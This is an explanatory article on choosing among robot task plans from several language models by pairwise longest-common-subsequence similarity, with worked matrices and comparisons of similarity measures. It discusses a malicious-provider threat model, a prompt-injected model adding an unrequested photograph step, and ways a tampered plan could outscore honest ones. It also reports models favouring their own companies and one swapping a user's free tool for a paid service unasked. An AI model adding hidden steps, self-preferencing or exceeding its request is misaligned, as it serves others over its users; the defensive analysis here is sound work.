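# Choosing among plans from several language models by pairwise similarity

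## What the consensus module does and where the idea comes from

A language model can turn a request in ordinary English into a plan, an ordered list of steps for a robot or software agent to carry out. But the model can get the plan wrong, and its supplier can make it return a plan that serves someone other than the user. One remedy is to send the same request to several models from different companies and have a consensus module compare their plans. The module scores how similar each pair of plans is, adds up each plan's similarity to the others, and passes on the plan with the highest total. It has no correct plan to check against, so its usefulness depends on whether agreement is good evidence of a good plan.

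### One request in a three-robot factory

In *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric*, Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund (2026) built such a system for an imagined factory with three robots, each with three skills the others lack. Atlas handles logistics (navigate, grasp, deposit), Vulcan handles fabrication (join, cut, paint) and Iris handles inspection (scan a QR code, measure, photograph). One organisation runs the robots, and users from a second organisation send requests.

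Suppose a user wants the factory to scan a part and paint it. The user types this into an app, which forwards it to a smart contract, a program that runs on a shared ledger. The contract logs the request. Meanwhile the app triggers four models: Mistral-Large from Mistral AI, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-flash from Google and Claude-3.5-Sonnet from Anthropic. The standard prompt tells a model that it is the central task planner, lists the robots and their skills, adds some rules and worked examples, and ends with the user's request. Each model replies with a list of robot-and-skill pairs. In the authors' own example, Atlas transfers the part, Iris scans its code, Atlas transfers it again, Vulcan paints it and Atlas transfers it once more. ("Transfer" is not among Atlas's three listed skills. Presumably it is shorthand for all three in a row.)

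The consensus module compares four plans, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 using their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. The scores fill a four-by-four table called the similarity matrix. A plan's consensus score is the sum of its row, including its similarity of 1 to itself, so the maximum is 4. Keramat and colleagues then multiply each plan's consensus score by its model's reputation score, which is the average of that model's past consensus scores, and choose the plan with the highest product.

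The winning plan goes back to the first smart contract, which writes it to the ledger and passes it to a second contract. The second contract splits the plan into steps and assigns each step to its robot. When a robot finishes, its app publishes a signal that starts the next step. In the tests, each robot was simulated by a program that reported success after a fixed delay. On a real factory floor, a failed step could leave all later steps waiting forever, so the authors suggest using timeouts or having a human step in.

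The system uses a ledger because the organisations involved may not fully trust one another. The ledger runs on Hyperledger Fabric, which admits only authorised members and keeps a record that nobody can change unnoticed, so anyone with access can later check what a user asked for and which plan the robots received. However, Caldarelli (2025) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that a blockchain can protect data once the data is on it but cannot establish that the data was true when it arrived. The ledger would preserve a bad plan that won the comparison, so protection against bad plans has to come from the selection step, which happens off the ledger.

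The prototype also has a weakness that adding more providers would not fix. The programs for all four models ran on one machine and reached the models through a single intermediary service, OpenRouter. This setup is sensible for an experiment, but in a working factory, whoever controlled the intermediary could alter all four plans at once, and whoever controlled the consensus module could ignore them.

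### Why several companies

The authors worry most about self-preferencing, in which a dominant supplier uses its position to push its own interests. They cite the European Commission's 2017 ruling that Google had used its dominance in search to suppress rival comparison-shopping services. They argue that a company whose model directs physical machines could do more harm than a search engine that buries a competitor's link.

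Researchers have found milder forms of this in models already on the market. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models rank AI companies on a range of tasks and compared the rankings with benchmark results. Models from every provider tested placed their own company's products higher than the benchmarks justified, by 0.2 positions, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest bias. In the word-association tests of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. These biases should weaken in a pool of models from several vendors, because each model favours a different company.

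Most models share some other biases. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 17,014 coding prompts and recorded whose services the resulting code used. Google and Amazon dominated. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs across the seven models relied on Google, and the figure was 98.6% for DeepSeek-V2.5, whose developer has no obvious reason to promote Google. Sometimes a model replaced a service already in the user's code without being asked. One of the researchers had asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to debug a program built on Dragonfly, a free tool for speech recognition, and got back a program that used Google's paid service. A consensus module would not correct a preference that most of its models share, so it would pick the plan that uses Google and report strong agreement.

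The second worry is that someone might tamper with a particular model, either by slipping instructions into its prompt or by training it to misbehave. Keramat and colleagues cover both worries with one threat model. They define a malicious provider as a model supplier, or anyone who has altered its model or prompt, that returns a plan serving ends other than the user's. They assume that fewer than a third of the providers are malicious and that the user does not know which. Four is therefore the smallest pool that can include an attacker, since a pool of three would allow none. In their experiment, they made Claude the attacker by adding an instruction to its prompt that it must always include a photograph of the object the robots were working on. The example is well chosen because the robots still paint the part as the user asked, while someone else also gets a picture of it.

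The figure of "fewer than a third" is best read as the share of faulty models the designers planned for, not as proof that the module can withstand that many. It comes from 1980 work by Pease, Shostak and Lamport on Byzantine faults, in which some computers in a network behave arbitrarily and may send different messages to different peers. The honest computers must still settle on one value by exchanging messages. In the factory, the models never exchange messages. Each gives one plan to a module that sees all four, and the scoring rule doesn't use a one-third threshold. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) also points out that the classical guarantees were proved for deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to language models. In that study's experiments, models negotiated with one another over a number, and a single disruptive participant was enough to prevent agreement.

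### The first ancestor: blockchain oracles

Blockchains have had a version of this problem from the start. Every computer that maintains the ledger must be able to rerun a smart contract and get the same result, so a contract cannot look something up online. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that the lookup could return different results at different times, and the computers would no longer match. Developers got around this with oracles, outside services that fetch a fact and submit it to the ledger. Bitcoin developers were using the word by 2011. An oracle brings back the trusted middleman that a blockchain was supposed to remove, so designers soon tried having several reporters submit the same fact.

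*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) gave the classic argument for why that might work. Each participant submits a figure, such as the price of a currency, without seeing the others' figures, and the system rewards those whose answers fall in the middle half. Buterin compares this to questioning suspects in separate rooms, where people who tell the truth will match each other without effort but liars have to agree on the same lie beforehand. He names collusion as the weak point, because anyone who controls more than half the votes can set the answer.

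Several prices can be reduced to a middle value, but several paragraphs can't, which became a problem once people wanted smart contracts to use language models. An LLM oracle is a service outside a blockchain that queries language models and submits the result to the blockchain. *SmartLLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an early one. *Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain* (Xian, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) then showed that the same model did not reliably give the same answer twice, even with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed. In the paper's system, C-LLM, a user names one model and all the nodes (ten in the experiments) query it. Each node publishes a fingerprint of its answer before the answer itself, so that no node can save money by copying another's answer. The nodes turn the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and add up each answer's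 similarity to the rest. They multiply that sum by the answering node's record of past agreement and pick the answer with the highest score.

Keramat and colleagues kept most of this design but changed two things. First, they replaced similarity of meaning with a measure that depends on the order of steps, since painting a part before cutting it is a different job from painting it afterward. Second, they considered that the model's supplier might cheat, whereas in C-LLM the possible cheat is a node operator between the user and the model, who could, for instance, secretly query a cheaper model and keep the difference in price.

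In later work on LLM oracles, Kota had three models from different developers settle 1,189 yes-or-no prediction-market questions. The best voting scheme got 83.43% right, about one percentage point more than the best single model, which got 82.42%.

### The second ancestor: picking the most typical output

The other source of the idea is a long-standing statistical rule for choosing among uncertain answers, which is to take the one with the lowest expected error. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule, called minimum Bayes risk, to a 1977 textbook by Bickel and Doksum. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied it to translation. In practice, a program draws a set of candidate outputs and treats each in turn as the right answer. If G(y, y′) measures how good y′ would be if y were correct, the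 program picks the y′ with the largest total of G(y, y′) over all the candidates y. When G is similarity, that total is the consensus score.

The rule's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of G. If G is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes a majority vote (strictly, a plurality vote). Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem from a single model and kept the most common final answer. On a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. They noted that their method needed a fixed set of possible answers, and that open-ended text would require a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

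In *Frustratingly Easy Model Ensemble for Abstractive Summarization*, Kobayashi (2018) had ten models each write a headline for the same news story. Since the headlines could all differ, a plain vote might find no majority, so Kobayashi chose the headline with the highest average similarity to the whole set. The consensus module does nearly the same thing with plans. The chosen headline or plan is the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to the other members, which is roughly the equivalent of a median for texts or plans. Kobayashi also noted that the method's output can never be better than the best candidate, because it only selects among them, and the module has the same limit.

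Kobayashi's ten models were copies of one design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, so it was reasonable to treat their headlines as independent draws from one source. The paper's mathematical justification relies on that assumption. It does not hold for four commercial models, which do not share one source, or for a model that somebody has instructed to add photographs, whose output is not a random draw.

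### Mistakes and tampering

Keramat and colleagues write that choosing the most similar plan filters out "incorrect or malicious plans". These are two separate jobs, as the history above suggests, since the translation researchers worried only about error and the oracle builders worried mostly about cheating.

For honest mistakes, the module relies on the same assumption as Wang and colleagues, that correct attempts tend to coincide and wrong ones tend to scatter. Most of the models don't have to be right. If two models out of five return the same correct plan and the other three return different wrong plans, the correct plan wins an exact-match vote, with two votes to one for each wrong plan. But if those three all return the same wrong plan, the correct plan loses. A shared error is the same wrong output from two or more models. Error correlation measures how much more often two models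 are wrong on the same requests than chance would predict. In the extreme case, every model in the pool is wrong, and the share of requests on which this happens is the co-failure rate, written β. On those requests, even a hypothetical ideal selector, which picks a correct plan whenever the candidates include one, would have no correct plan to pick.

The correct plans also have to look alike. Keramat and colleagues assume that each request has exactly one correct plan, and they adjusted the number of robots, the number of skills and the models' randomness setting to make that true. If the factory had a second painting robot, two models could produce different but correct plans, and the module would score them as disagreeing.

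Tampering is different because the attacker chooses what to submit and has no reason to make its plan unlike the others. Its best move may be to write the plan it expects everyone else to write and add a single step. The user's protection depends on a limit on how many providers are malicious, some reason to think they are not working together, and a visible difference between what the attacker wants and what an honest model would write. Xian and colleagues assume that at most half of their nodes are malicious and that those nodes do not collude. Whether the honest answers are correct hardly matters here. Xian and colleagues define the "truth" their system is meant to find as untampered data that reflects the majority, even if its content is not entirely accurate, and their accuracy figures measure how often the chosen answer was unaltered.

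Catching tampering and catching a model's own mistakes also call for different pools. Ten nodes that all query the same model are good at catching tampering, because the honest answers are similar and an altered one stands out. They offer little protection against the model's own mistakes, since the honest nodes will tend to relay the same one. Four models from four companies are more likely to make different mistakes, but their honest plans will also differ more from one another, which makes a tampered plan harder to detect.

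A plan may get a low consensus score because it came from a bad model or an attacker, or because its model noticed something the others missed. The user cannot tell from the score which of these happened, or whether either did. Caldarelli describes the same problem with price data, where systems that discard outliers sometimes discard correct values. The factory's rule selects the plan with the highest score, however low, so the robots get a plan even when all four models disagree. The alternative is abstention, where the module passes on no plan and leaves the decision to someone who can look at the part.

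## Making plans comparable and scoring their similarity

The plans must be in the same format before the module can score their similarity. If one model writes a paragraph and another a numbered list, or if they use different names for the same action, a program that compares steps will find disagreement where there is none. The module also can't detect a difference that the format leaves out, whatever formula it uses.

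### Getting four models to write the same kind of plan

Keramat and colleagues make the plans comparable mainly by prompting every model to write its steps as robot-and-skill pairs such as "Vulcan: Paint". They considered two richer formats: behaviour trees, which can include conditions and fallbacks, and directed acyclic graphs, which have an arrow from one step to another wherever the first must finish before the second can start. They chose a plain list because it is simpler to run and compare.

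Models given the same prompt can still use different vocabularies. Suppose one model writes "Atlas: Transfer", as in the paper's example, and another spells out each transfer as Navigate, Grasp, Deposit. The plan to scan and paint a part then has five steps in the first version and eleven in the second, and only ScanQR and Paint appear in both. The module's formula, explained below, would give the pair 2/11, or about 0.18, even though the robots would do the same thing in both cases.

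One remedy is to clean up the plans before comparing them. In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) had language models turn household commands into robot actions, then used keywords to match each action to one the robot accepts. Their program removed any action that had no match, involved a nonexistent object, repeated the previous action or did nothing (such as "wait"). This suits their setting, because they expect a person to edit the plan in a drag-and-drop tool before a robot runs it.

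Silently deleting steps is riskier in a consensus module because nobody checks the plan afterwards. A plan with a missing step might win the comparison and then fail on the factory floor. If the module compared the cleaned plans but passed on the original, an attacker could hide an extra step by giving it a name that isn't on the cleaner's list. Mapping known synonyms to one name is reasonable, but when a step has no match on the list, it seems safer to reject the whole plan.

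That can eliminate many plans. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, wrote a fairly tolerant parser, which accepts both "t0" and "truck0" as names for the same truck. In their 2026 runs they still lost 5,479 of the 16,000 plans they expected, because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the parser couldn't turn into a plan. Their models included small open ones, so four large commercial models would probably do better. But losing even one plan from a pool of four leaves too few to handle the one attacker the designers planned for. If only two plans remain, each one's consensus score is 1 plus the same similarity, so the scores tie.

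### What "robot: skill" leaves out

The step "Atlas: Navigate" has no destination, "Atlas: Grasp" has no object and "Vulcan: Paint" has no colour. If one model's plan is to send the finished part to the customer's loading bay and another's is to send it somewhere else, the two plans are identical when written as robot-and-skill pairs. They get a similarity of 1, and every later stage, including the reputation score and the ledger record, treats them as the same plan. Another part of the system must then supply the destination before Atlas can move, and comparing the plans does not protect against an error or an attack there.

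Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, deliberately leave out objects when comparing plans. They use plan similarity to choose worked examples for a prompt. Shortening "unstack block A from block B, put down block A" to "unstack, put down" helps because a useful example may involve different blocks.

They also tried two versions that put the objects back. One kept a separate list of actions for each object, and it was the only one of their representations that did not clearly beat choosing examples at random. They suspect the lists were too short to give stable scores. The other replaced each action with the changes it makes to the world. Putting down block A became three changes: the block is no longer in the hand, the hand is empty, and the block is on the table. This version did better overall than the plain actions.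 The test measured how well each version picked examples for 100 block-stacking problems, so it does not show whether either would expose a bad plan.

More detail can also make similar plans look different. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two 15-step delivery plans that are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Only 25% of the distinct actions across the two plans appear in both, because nine of the fifteen steps name the truck. Keramat and colleagues avoid this problem by naming only a type of robot in their plans. If the factory had several robots of that type, the second smart contract could pick whichever was free. A good format therefore leaves out choices that don't matter, such as which of two identical trucks to use, and keeps the ones that do, such as where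 the truck goes.

A factory could do this by writing steps like "Atlas: Navigate(paint booth)". It would then need a rule for when two steps match. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system that generates training data for software agents, compares core parameters strictly but ignores capitalisation and very small differences between numbers. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools, every expected parameter must match, but the agent may add optional ones. Armony and colleagues give the right action with the wrong parameters a quarter of the credit for an exact match.

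Partial credit makes sense for measuring how close a model came to a correct plan. A consensus module should probably be stricter, because an attacker may want the right action performed on the wrong object, or a photograph with an extra "send to" field. The factory would also need a fixed list of objects and places, because otherwise "paint booth" and "booth 2" would cause the same trouble as "Transfer".

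### The longest common subsequence

Keramat and colleagues score two plans, P1 and P2, with this formula:

similarity = |LCS(P1, P2)| / max(|P1|, |P2|)

The bars mean "number of steps in", so the score is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the longer plan. Identical plans get 1, and plans with no steps in common get 0.

Take a plan with the steps Grasp, ScanQR, Paint, Navigate, Deposit, and a second plan that is the same except that Paint comes before ScanQR. If the paint covers the code, the second plan fails. (The robots' names are left off here, since each skill belongs to only one robot.)

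The standard way to find the longest common subsequence is to fill in a table, with one plan down the side and the other along the top. This avoids trying every possible subsequence, of which a 20-step plan has more than a million. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point in both plans. If the cell's two steps match, its value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. If they don't, its value is the larger of the values above it and to its left. Anything outside the table counts as 0.

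| | Grasp | Paint | ScanQR | Navigate | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grasp** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ScanQR** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Paint** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Navigate** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Deposit** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right corner gives the length of the longest common subsequence, which is four steps, either Grasp, ScanQR, Navigate, Deposit or Grasp, Paint, Navigate, Deposit. It can't include both ScanQR and Paint, because the plans put them in opposite orders. The similarity is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. A measure that only counted how often each step appears would give 1.

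Dividing by the length of the longer plan lowers the score when a plan is padded. If the formula divided by the length of the shorter plan, an attacker could copy an honest plan, add any number of extra steps and still score 1. But the penalty for one extra step shrinks as plans get longer. Adding a step to a five-step plan gives a score of 5/6, or 0.83, while adding one to a twenty-step plan gives 20/21, or 0.95.

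Every step also counts the same. An unnecessary Navigate lowers the score as much as an unrequested Cut, even though the Cut may ruin the part and the Navigate only wastes a minute. One could give dangerous steps more weight. The table method still works if each match adds the step's weight instead of 1 and the final division uses the heavier plan's total weight. With a weight of 10 for Photograph and 1 for everything else, adding a photograph to the five-step plan would give 5/15, or 0.33, instead of 0.83. But someone would have to decide in advance which steps are dangerous, and that often depends on the situation, as with painting, which is ruinous only if it comes before the scan.

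### Other ways to compare two lists

Three pairs of plans show how the alternative measures differ. The first is the pair above, where one plan puts painting before scanning. In the second, the plans have the same five steps, but one adds a photograph at the end. In the third, one part is waiting at Iris to be scanned and measured, and another is at Vulcan to be cut and painted. One plan is ScanQR, Measure, Cut, Paint, the other is Cut, Paint, ScanQR, Measure, and both are correct. An ideal measure would give the first two pairs low scores and the third a high score.

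| Measure | Paints before scanning (bad) | Adds a photograph (bad) | Swaps two separate jobs (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCS | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Longest unbroken run | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Edit distance | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Step counts | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Action overlap | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Matched steps plus order | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

None of them manages it, and LCS gives its lowest score to the only harmless change.

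A majority vote compares plans by exact match. This detects every difference that the format records, but it treats two plans that differ in one step the same as two plans with nothing in common.

Zhao and colleagues score similarity by finding the longest unbroken run of steps that appears in both plans, squaring its length and dividing by the product of the plans' lengths. When Paint comes too early in one plan, the longest run is Navigate, Deposit, and the score is 4/25. The score depends heavily on where a change falls. Adding a photograph at the end of the plan gives 0.83, but adding it between ScanQR and Paint gives 0.30, so an attacker could keep the score higher by putting the extra step last. Armony and colleagues combine this kind of run with the ordinary LCS and give the run two thirds of the weight, because an unbroken match is harder to achieve.

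Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one plan into the other. The score in the table is 1 minus the ratio of that number to the length of the longer plan, so it falls between 0 and 1. Swapping two neighbouring steps takes two edits. Armony and colleagues also count moving a step as a single edit, which would raise the score for painting too early from 0.6 to 0.8, the same as its LCS score.

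Step counts do not reflect order at all. TF-IDF, a standard method for comparing documents, refines these counts by giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. It would not detect that the painting came too early. But if only one plan in four included a photograph, TF-IDF would give that word more weight than an ordinary step, whereas LCS cannot weight steps by rarity.

Sentence embeddings, which Xian and colleagues used for written answers, depend less on exact wording. A network such as SBERT turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Transfer" and "move" therefore come out close together, while LCS treats them as unrelated. SBERT processes words in order, so swapping two steps changes the numbers a little, but two plans with the same steps in different orders still come out very similar. In Keramat and colleagues' tests,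 LCS separated the altered plans from the honest ones better than either SBERT or TF-IDF did.

Action overlap comes from research on automated planning. It divides the number of distinct actions that both plans contain by the number that appear in either. It ignores the order of actions and how often each one occurs, so painting a part twice counts the same as painting it once.

The measure in the last row combines two of these ideas. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) introduced it to fix an older embedding-based measure that ignored order and did not penalise extra steps. The new measure pairs each step with the most similar unused step in the other plan and gives 0 for any step left over. It then computes Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of steps are in the same order with how many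 are in the opposite order. The final score is 70% content and 30% order.

To test the order part, the researchers shuffled the steps of 233 correct plans. The order score fell from 1 to an average of 0.531. But because order makes up only 30% of the total score, a shuffled plan with all the right steps would still average about 0.86. On a separate set of 16 plans, the measure separated correct plans from incorrect ones slightly better without the order part. Most of the incorrect plans in that set had a wrong object or a missing step, so there were few ordering errors to detect.

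### When order doesn't matter

The request leaves the order of the two separate jobs open, but the robots work through a list one step at a time, so the plan format forces a model to put one job first. Two honest models that choose differently get a similarity of 0.5. An attacker that copies one of their plans and adds a photograph gets 0.8 with the original, so the honest model that started with the other job looks more suspicious than the attacker.

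Changing the formula can't fix this, because nothing in the lists distinguishes a harmful swap from a harmless one. The module would need the information that paint covers the code and that measuring one part doesn't affect cutting another.

Automated planners do have this kind of knowledge, because they search for a plan using a formal description of what each action requires and changes. In *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) wanted such planners to return several plans that were really different, for instance so that a web service could fall back on one if another failed. They compared plans by their actions, by the states the world passes through, and by their causal links. A causal link records that one action makes something true that a later action needs.

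In one example, three plans reach the same three goals. The first carries out three actions at the same time, and the second carries out the same actions one after another. The third also works one step at a time, but replaces two of the actions with others that have the same effects and depend on earlier steps. Compared by action overlap or causal links, the first two plans are identical and the third is different. Compared by their sequence of states, the second and third are identical, because the world changes in the same way in both, and the first is different. Whether two plans "agree" therefore depends on whether the user cares about actions, causal links or states.

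A partial order, which records only which steps must come before others, would be a useful format for the factory. If Iris has to scan the code on the first part to know what to measure, then ScanQR must come before Measure, and for the other job Cut must come before Paint. Both honest plans meet these requirements, whichever job comes first, so their similarity would be 1. For the part that needs scanning and painting, ScanQR must come before Paint, and the plan that paints first breaks that requirement.

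The models could supply these requirements by returning a graph instead of a list, but a model that fails to account for paint covering the code will leave out the arrow for that requirement. Engineers could instead write down what each skill needs and changes, and a program could compute the arrows from that. This takes more effort, but it doesn't rely on the companies whose plans the module is checking.

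Using a partial-order measure from planning research may not work either, because planning researchers usually look for differences between plans. Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example of two valid plans for a planetary rover that contain the same ten actions, except that one plan moves a single action to the end. LCS would give them a similarity of 0.9. Their partial-order measure gives only 4/9, because their simple method of extracting the order grouped the moved action with a different neighbour. They count this as a success, since they want to tell the plans apart. The designer of a consensus module should first check that the measure gives harmless reorderings a score of 1.

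### Comparing where the plans end up

Another approach is to run both plans in a simulator and compare the results. If both parts end up finished and in the right place, the order of the jobs doesn't matter.

This also handles plans that do the same thing in different steps. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of filling a tank with 20 units. Two calls that each add 10 have the same effect as one call that adds 20, though neither matches it. A plan that adds 20 and then 10 includes the correct call but overfills the tank. τ-Bench, a widely used test of software agents, works on the same principle, and *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that it accepts many different sequences of actions as long as they lead to the right final state.

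Porfirio and colleagues score a model's plan against a human's. They divide the difference between the two plans' final states by the difference between the human plan's final state and the starting state, then subtract the result from 1. This works when one plan is the standard, but a consensus module has no standard, so the score for a pair would depend on which plan was treated as one. The module could instead count the changes to the world that both plans make and divide by the number that at least one of them makes.

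*AgentSkiller* has a similar asymmetry. Its state check passes an agent that makes all the required changes, even if it also makes others. This is fine for harmless extras, but an attacker's additions would pass too.

A more serious problem is that some steps don't change the state. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls these steps reads. They return information, as a search or a lookup does, and leave everything as it was. Taking a photograph is a read, so if the simulator tracks only the parts, a plan with a secret photograph gets the same final state as one without it. Keramat and colleagues simulated this attack, and final-state comparison would give it a perfect score. The evaluation in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separately checks that each change an agent made was permitted, but it also ignores reads. The factory could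 avoid this problem by having the simulator record every photograph as a change.

Comparing the states a plan passes through, as Srivastava and colleagues do, gives more information about how it reaches its result. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) gives an example of two plans with no actions in common. Their distance is 1, the maximum, if one compares actions, and comparing states reduces this to 13/18 or 1/2, depending on the formula. But comparing states brings back the problem with harmless reordering. Halfway through the two separate jobs, one plan has finished the first job and the other has finished the second, so their states differ until the end.

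Combining measures may work better than using any one alone. *RC-GRPO* requires the final state to be right and every expected action to appear somewhere in the agent's run, in any order. A consensus module could similarly compare final states and check whether either plan contains steps that the other lacks. The two separate jobs would pass both tests, and the photograph would fail the test for missing steps. Painting before scanning would fail the final-state test, provided the simulator records whether the scan succeeded.

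Srivastava and colleagues point out that comparing actions requires only the plans, while comparing states requires a simulator and comparing causal links requires a description of what each action needs and does. Building the simulator takes the most work. Once a factory has a description of its actions, it can also run a plan validator, which checks whether a single plan would work.

### Asking another model

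The module could also use a language model to judge whether two plans are equivalent. A good judge might infer that "Transfer" means Navigate, Grasp, Deposit, or that paint covers a code, without anyone having written either fact down.

The Persian benchmark tested something close to this. The researchers gave seven candidate judges a photograph of the scene, the instruction, a correct plan and a second plan, and asked each model whether the second plan was correct. They chose Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was right on 14 of 16 test cases (88%). Three people then rated 79 other plans from 1 to 5. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.58 with the average human rating, compared with 0.68 for the researchers' own formula. Part of that gap may arise because a yes-or-no verdict can't follow a five-point scale as closely as a continuous score can.

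Judges may also handle harmless reordering poorly. Armony and colleagues cite earlier work by Lal and colleagues, who found that models barely beat chance at predicting the order of actions and wrongly changed their answers when independent steps were swapped. Newer models may well do better, but a factory would have to test its judge on such pairs before trusting it. A judge from one of the four suppliers already in the pool would be judging its own supplier's plan, and using a fifth supplier would mean trusting one company with every comparison.

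## Selecting one plan from the similarity matrix

After scoring every pair of plans, the module has to choose one plan. Keramat and colleagues sum each row of the matrix, then adjust the totals for each model's track record. Summing the rows is a well-understood statistical rule, but the adjustment is harder to defend because the track record only measures how often a model agreed with the others.

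### Adding up the rows

Without the track record, the module simply fills in the matrix, adds up each row and returns the plan with the highest consensus score.

Suppose models A and B both return Grasp, ScanQR, Paint, Navigate, Deposit, which is correct. Model C leaves out ScanQR. Model D, whose supplier is malicious, returns the correct plan with an unrequested Photograph after ScanQR. The LCS formula gives this matrix:

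| | A | B | C | D | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.63 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.63 |
| **C** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.27 |
| **D** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.33 |

A and B tie for first place, and since their plans are identical, the module can return either one. The robots scan and paint the part but do not photograph it.

However, the tampered plan ranks above the untampered but incomplete one, and this happens for plans of any length. If the correct plan has m steps, a copy with one step missing has a similarity of (m − 1)/m to it, while a copy with one step added has a similarity of m/(m + 1), which is always larger. This is a problem if the main worry is a supplier who wants the robots to do something extra.

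The correct plan is selected here only because two models wrote it. If B had also omitted the scan, the incomplete plan would score 3.47 and A's correct plan 3.43, so the part would go to the paint booth unscanned.

### Why the winner is the medoid

If the distance between two plans is 1 minus their similarity, a plan's total distance to a pool of n plans is n minus its consensus score. The plan with the highest score is therefore the medoid, the plan with the smallest total distance. A's total distance is 0.37 and D's is 0.67.

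Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, pointed out the same equivalence for text and tested it. They used a small Mistral model to sample 128 responses to each of 1,000 instructions, turned the responses into vectors, and measured how far each one lay from the centre of its group. Responses further from the centre tended to have lower average similarity to the others, with a correlation of −0.57 when the vectors were described with two dimensions and −0.85 with ten. A high consensus score therefore means that a plan is near the middle of the plans the models wrote.

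The rule is also equivalent to minimum Bayes risk if each of the four candidates is equally likely to be the correct plan. Under that assumption, A's expected similarity to the correct plan is 3.63/4, or about 0.91, and D's is 0.83. Dividing every score by four doesn't change their order, so the row sum and the expected similarity pick the same plan. These probabilities are only an assumption, and if all four plans are wrong, 0.91 doesn't estimate anything useful.

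With exact matching, the rule becomes a plurality vote, in which A and B get 2 points and C and D get 1. With LCS, it is closer to range voting as Bertsch and colleagues describe it, where each voter scores every candidate and the highest total wins. Partial scores help when no two plans are identical, since a plurality vote would then end in a four-way tie. But they also give a tampered plan credit for everything it copied. In the example, D gets 2.33 points from the other three plans and would get none from them in a plurality vote.

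### Ties, small pools and cost

Ties between different plans are more awkward than the tie between A and B. If two models return one plan and two return another, all four consensus scores are equal, however similar or different the two plans are. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) breaks ties by choosing the participant with the lowest identifier. In the factory, this would give the supplier listed first a small permanent advantage. A random choice is fairer, but an auditor who reran the selection later might get a different plan. The module could avoid both problems by computing a pseudorandom choice from the fingerprint of the user's request, which the ledger already stores.

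Two plans always tie because they share one similarity score. With three, the rule picks the plan that is not in the least similar pair. This can go wrong when there are two good ways to do a job. Suppose the user wants two parts joined and painted, and one of the four models returns nothing usable. The other three return "Join, Paint", "Paint, Join" and "Paint, Join, Paint". The first two plans have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, but each has a similarity of 0.67 to the third. The third plan therefore wins by 2.33 to 2.17, and the robots paint the parts twice.

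A pool of n plans has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 6 for four plans, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. The number of pairs hardly matters with LCS, since comparing two 20-step plans means filling in a table of 400 cells, which takes far less time than the roughly two seconds Keramat and colleagues' models took on average to reply. It matters more if a language model judges each pair, because ten plans would need 45 extra calls. One way to make fewer calls, which Bertsch and colleagues describe from earlier translation research, is to narrow the field with a measure that needs less computation and then use the more demanding one on the remaining candidates. Comparing final states requires only one simulation per plan, because the module can record the results and then compare them.

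### Weighting by reputation

Keramat and colleagues multiply each plan's consensus score by the reputation score of the model that produced it, which is the average of that model's past consensus scores, and choose the plan with the highest product. For example, suppose one plan has a consensus score of 3.0 and comes from a model with a reputation of 3.2, while another has a score of 2.8 and comes from a model with a reputation of 3.5. The products are 9.6 and 9.8, so the second plan is chosen even though it is less similar to the rest of the pool.

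The same two reputations would change the result in the four-plan example. If A's and B's models had a reputation of 3.2 and D's had 3.5, A's plan would get 11.63 and the tampered plan 11.67.

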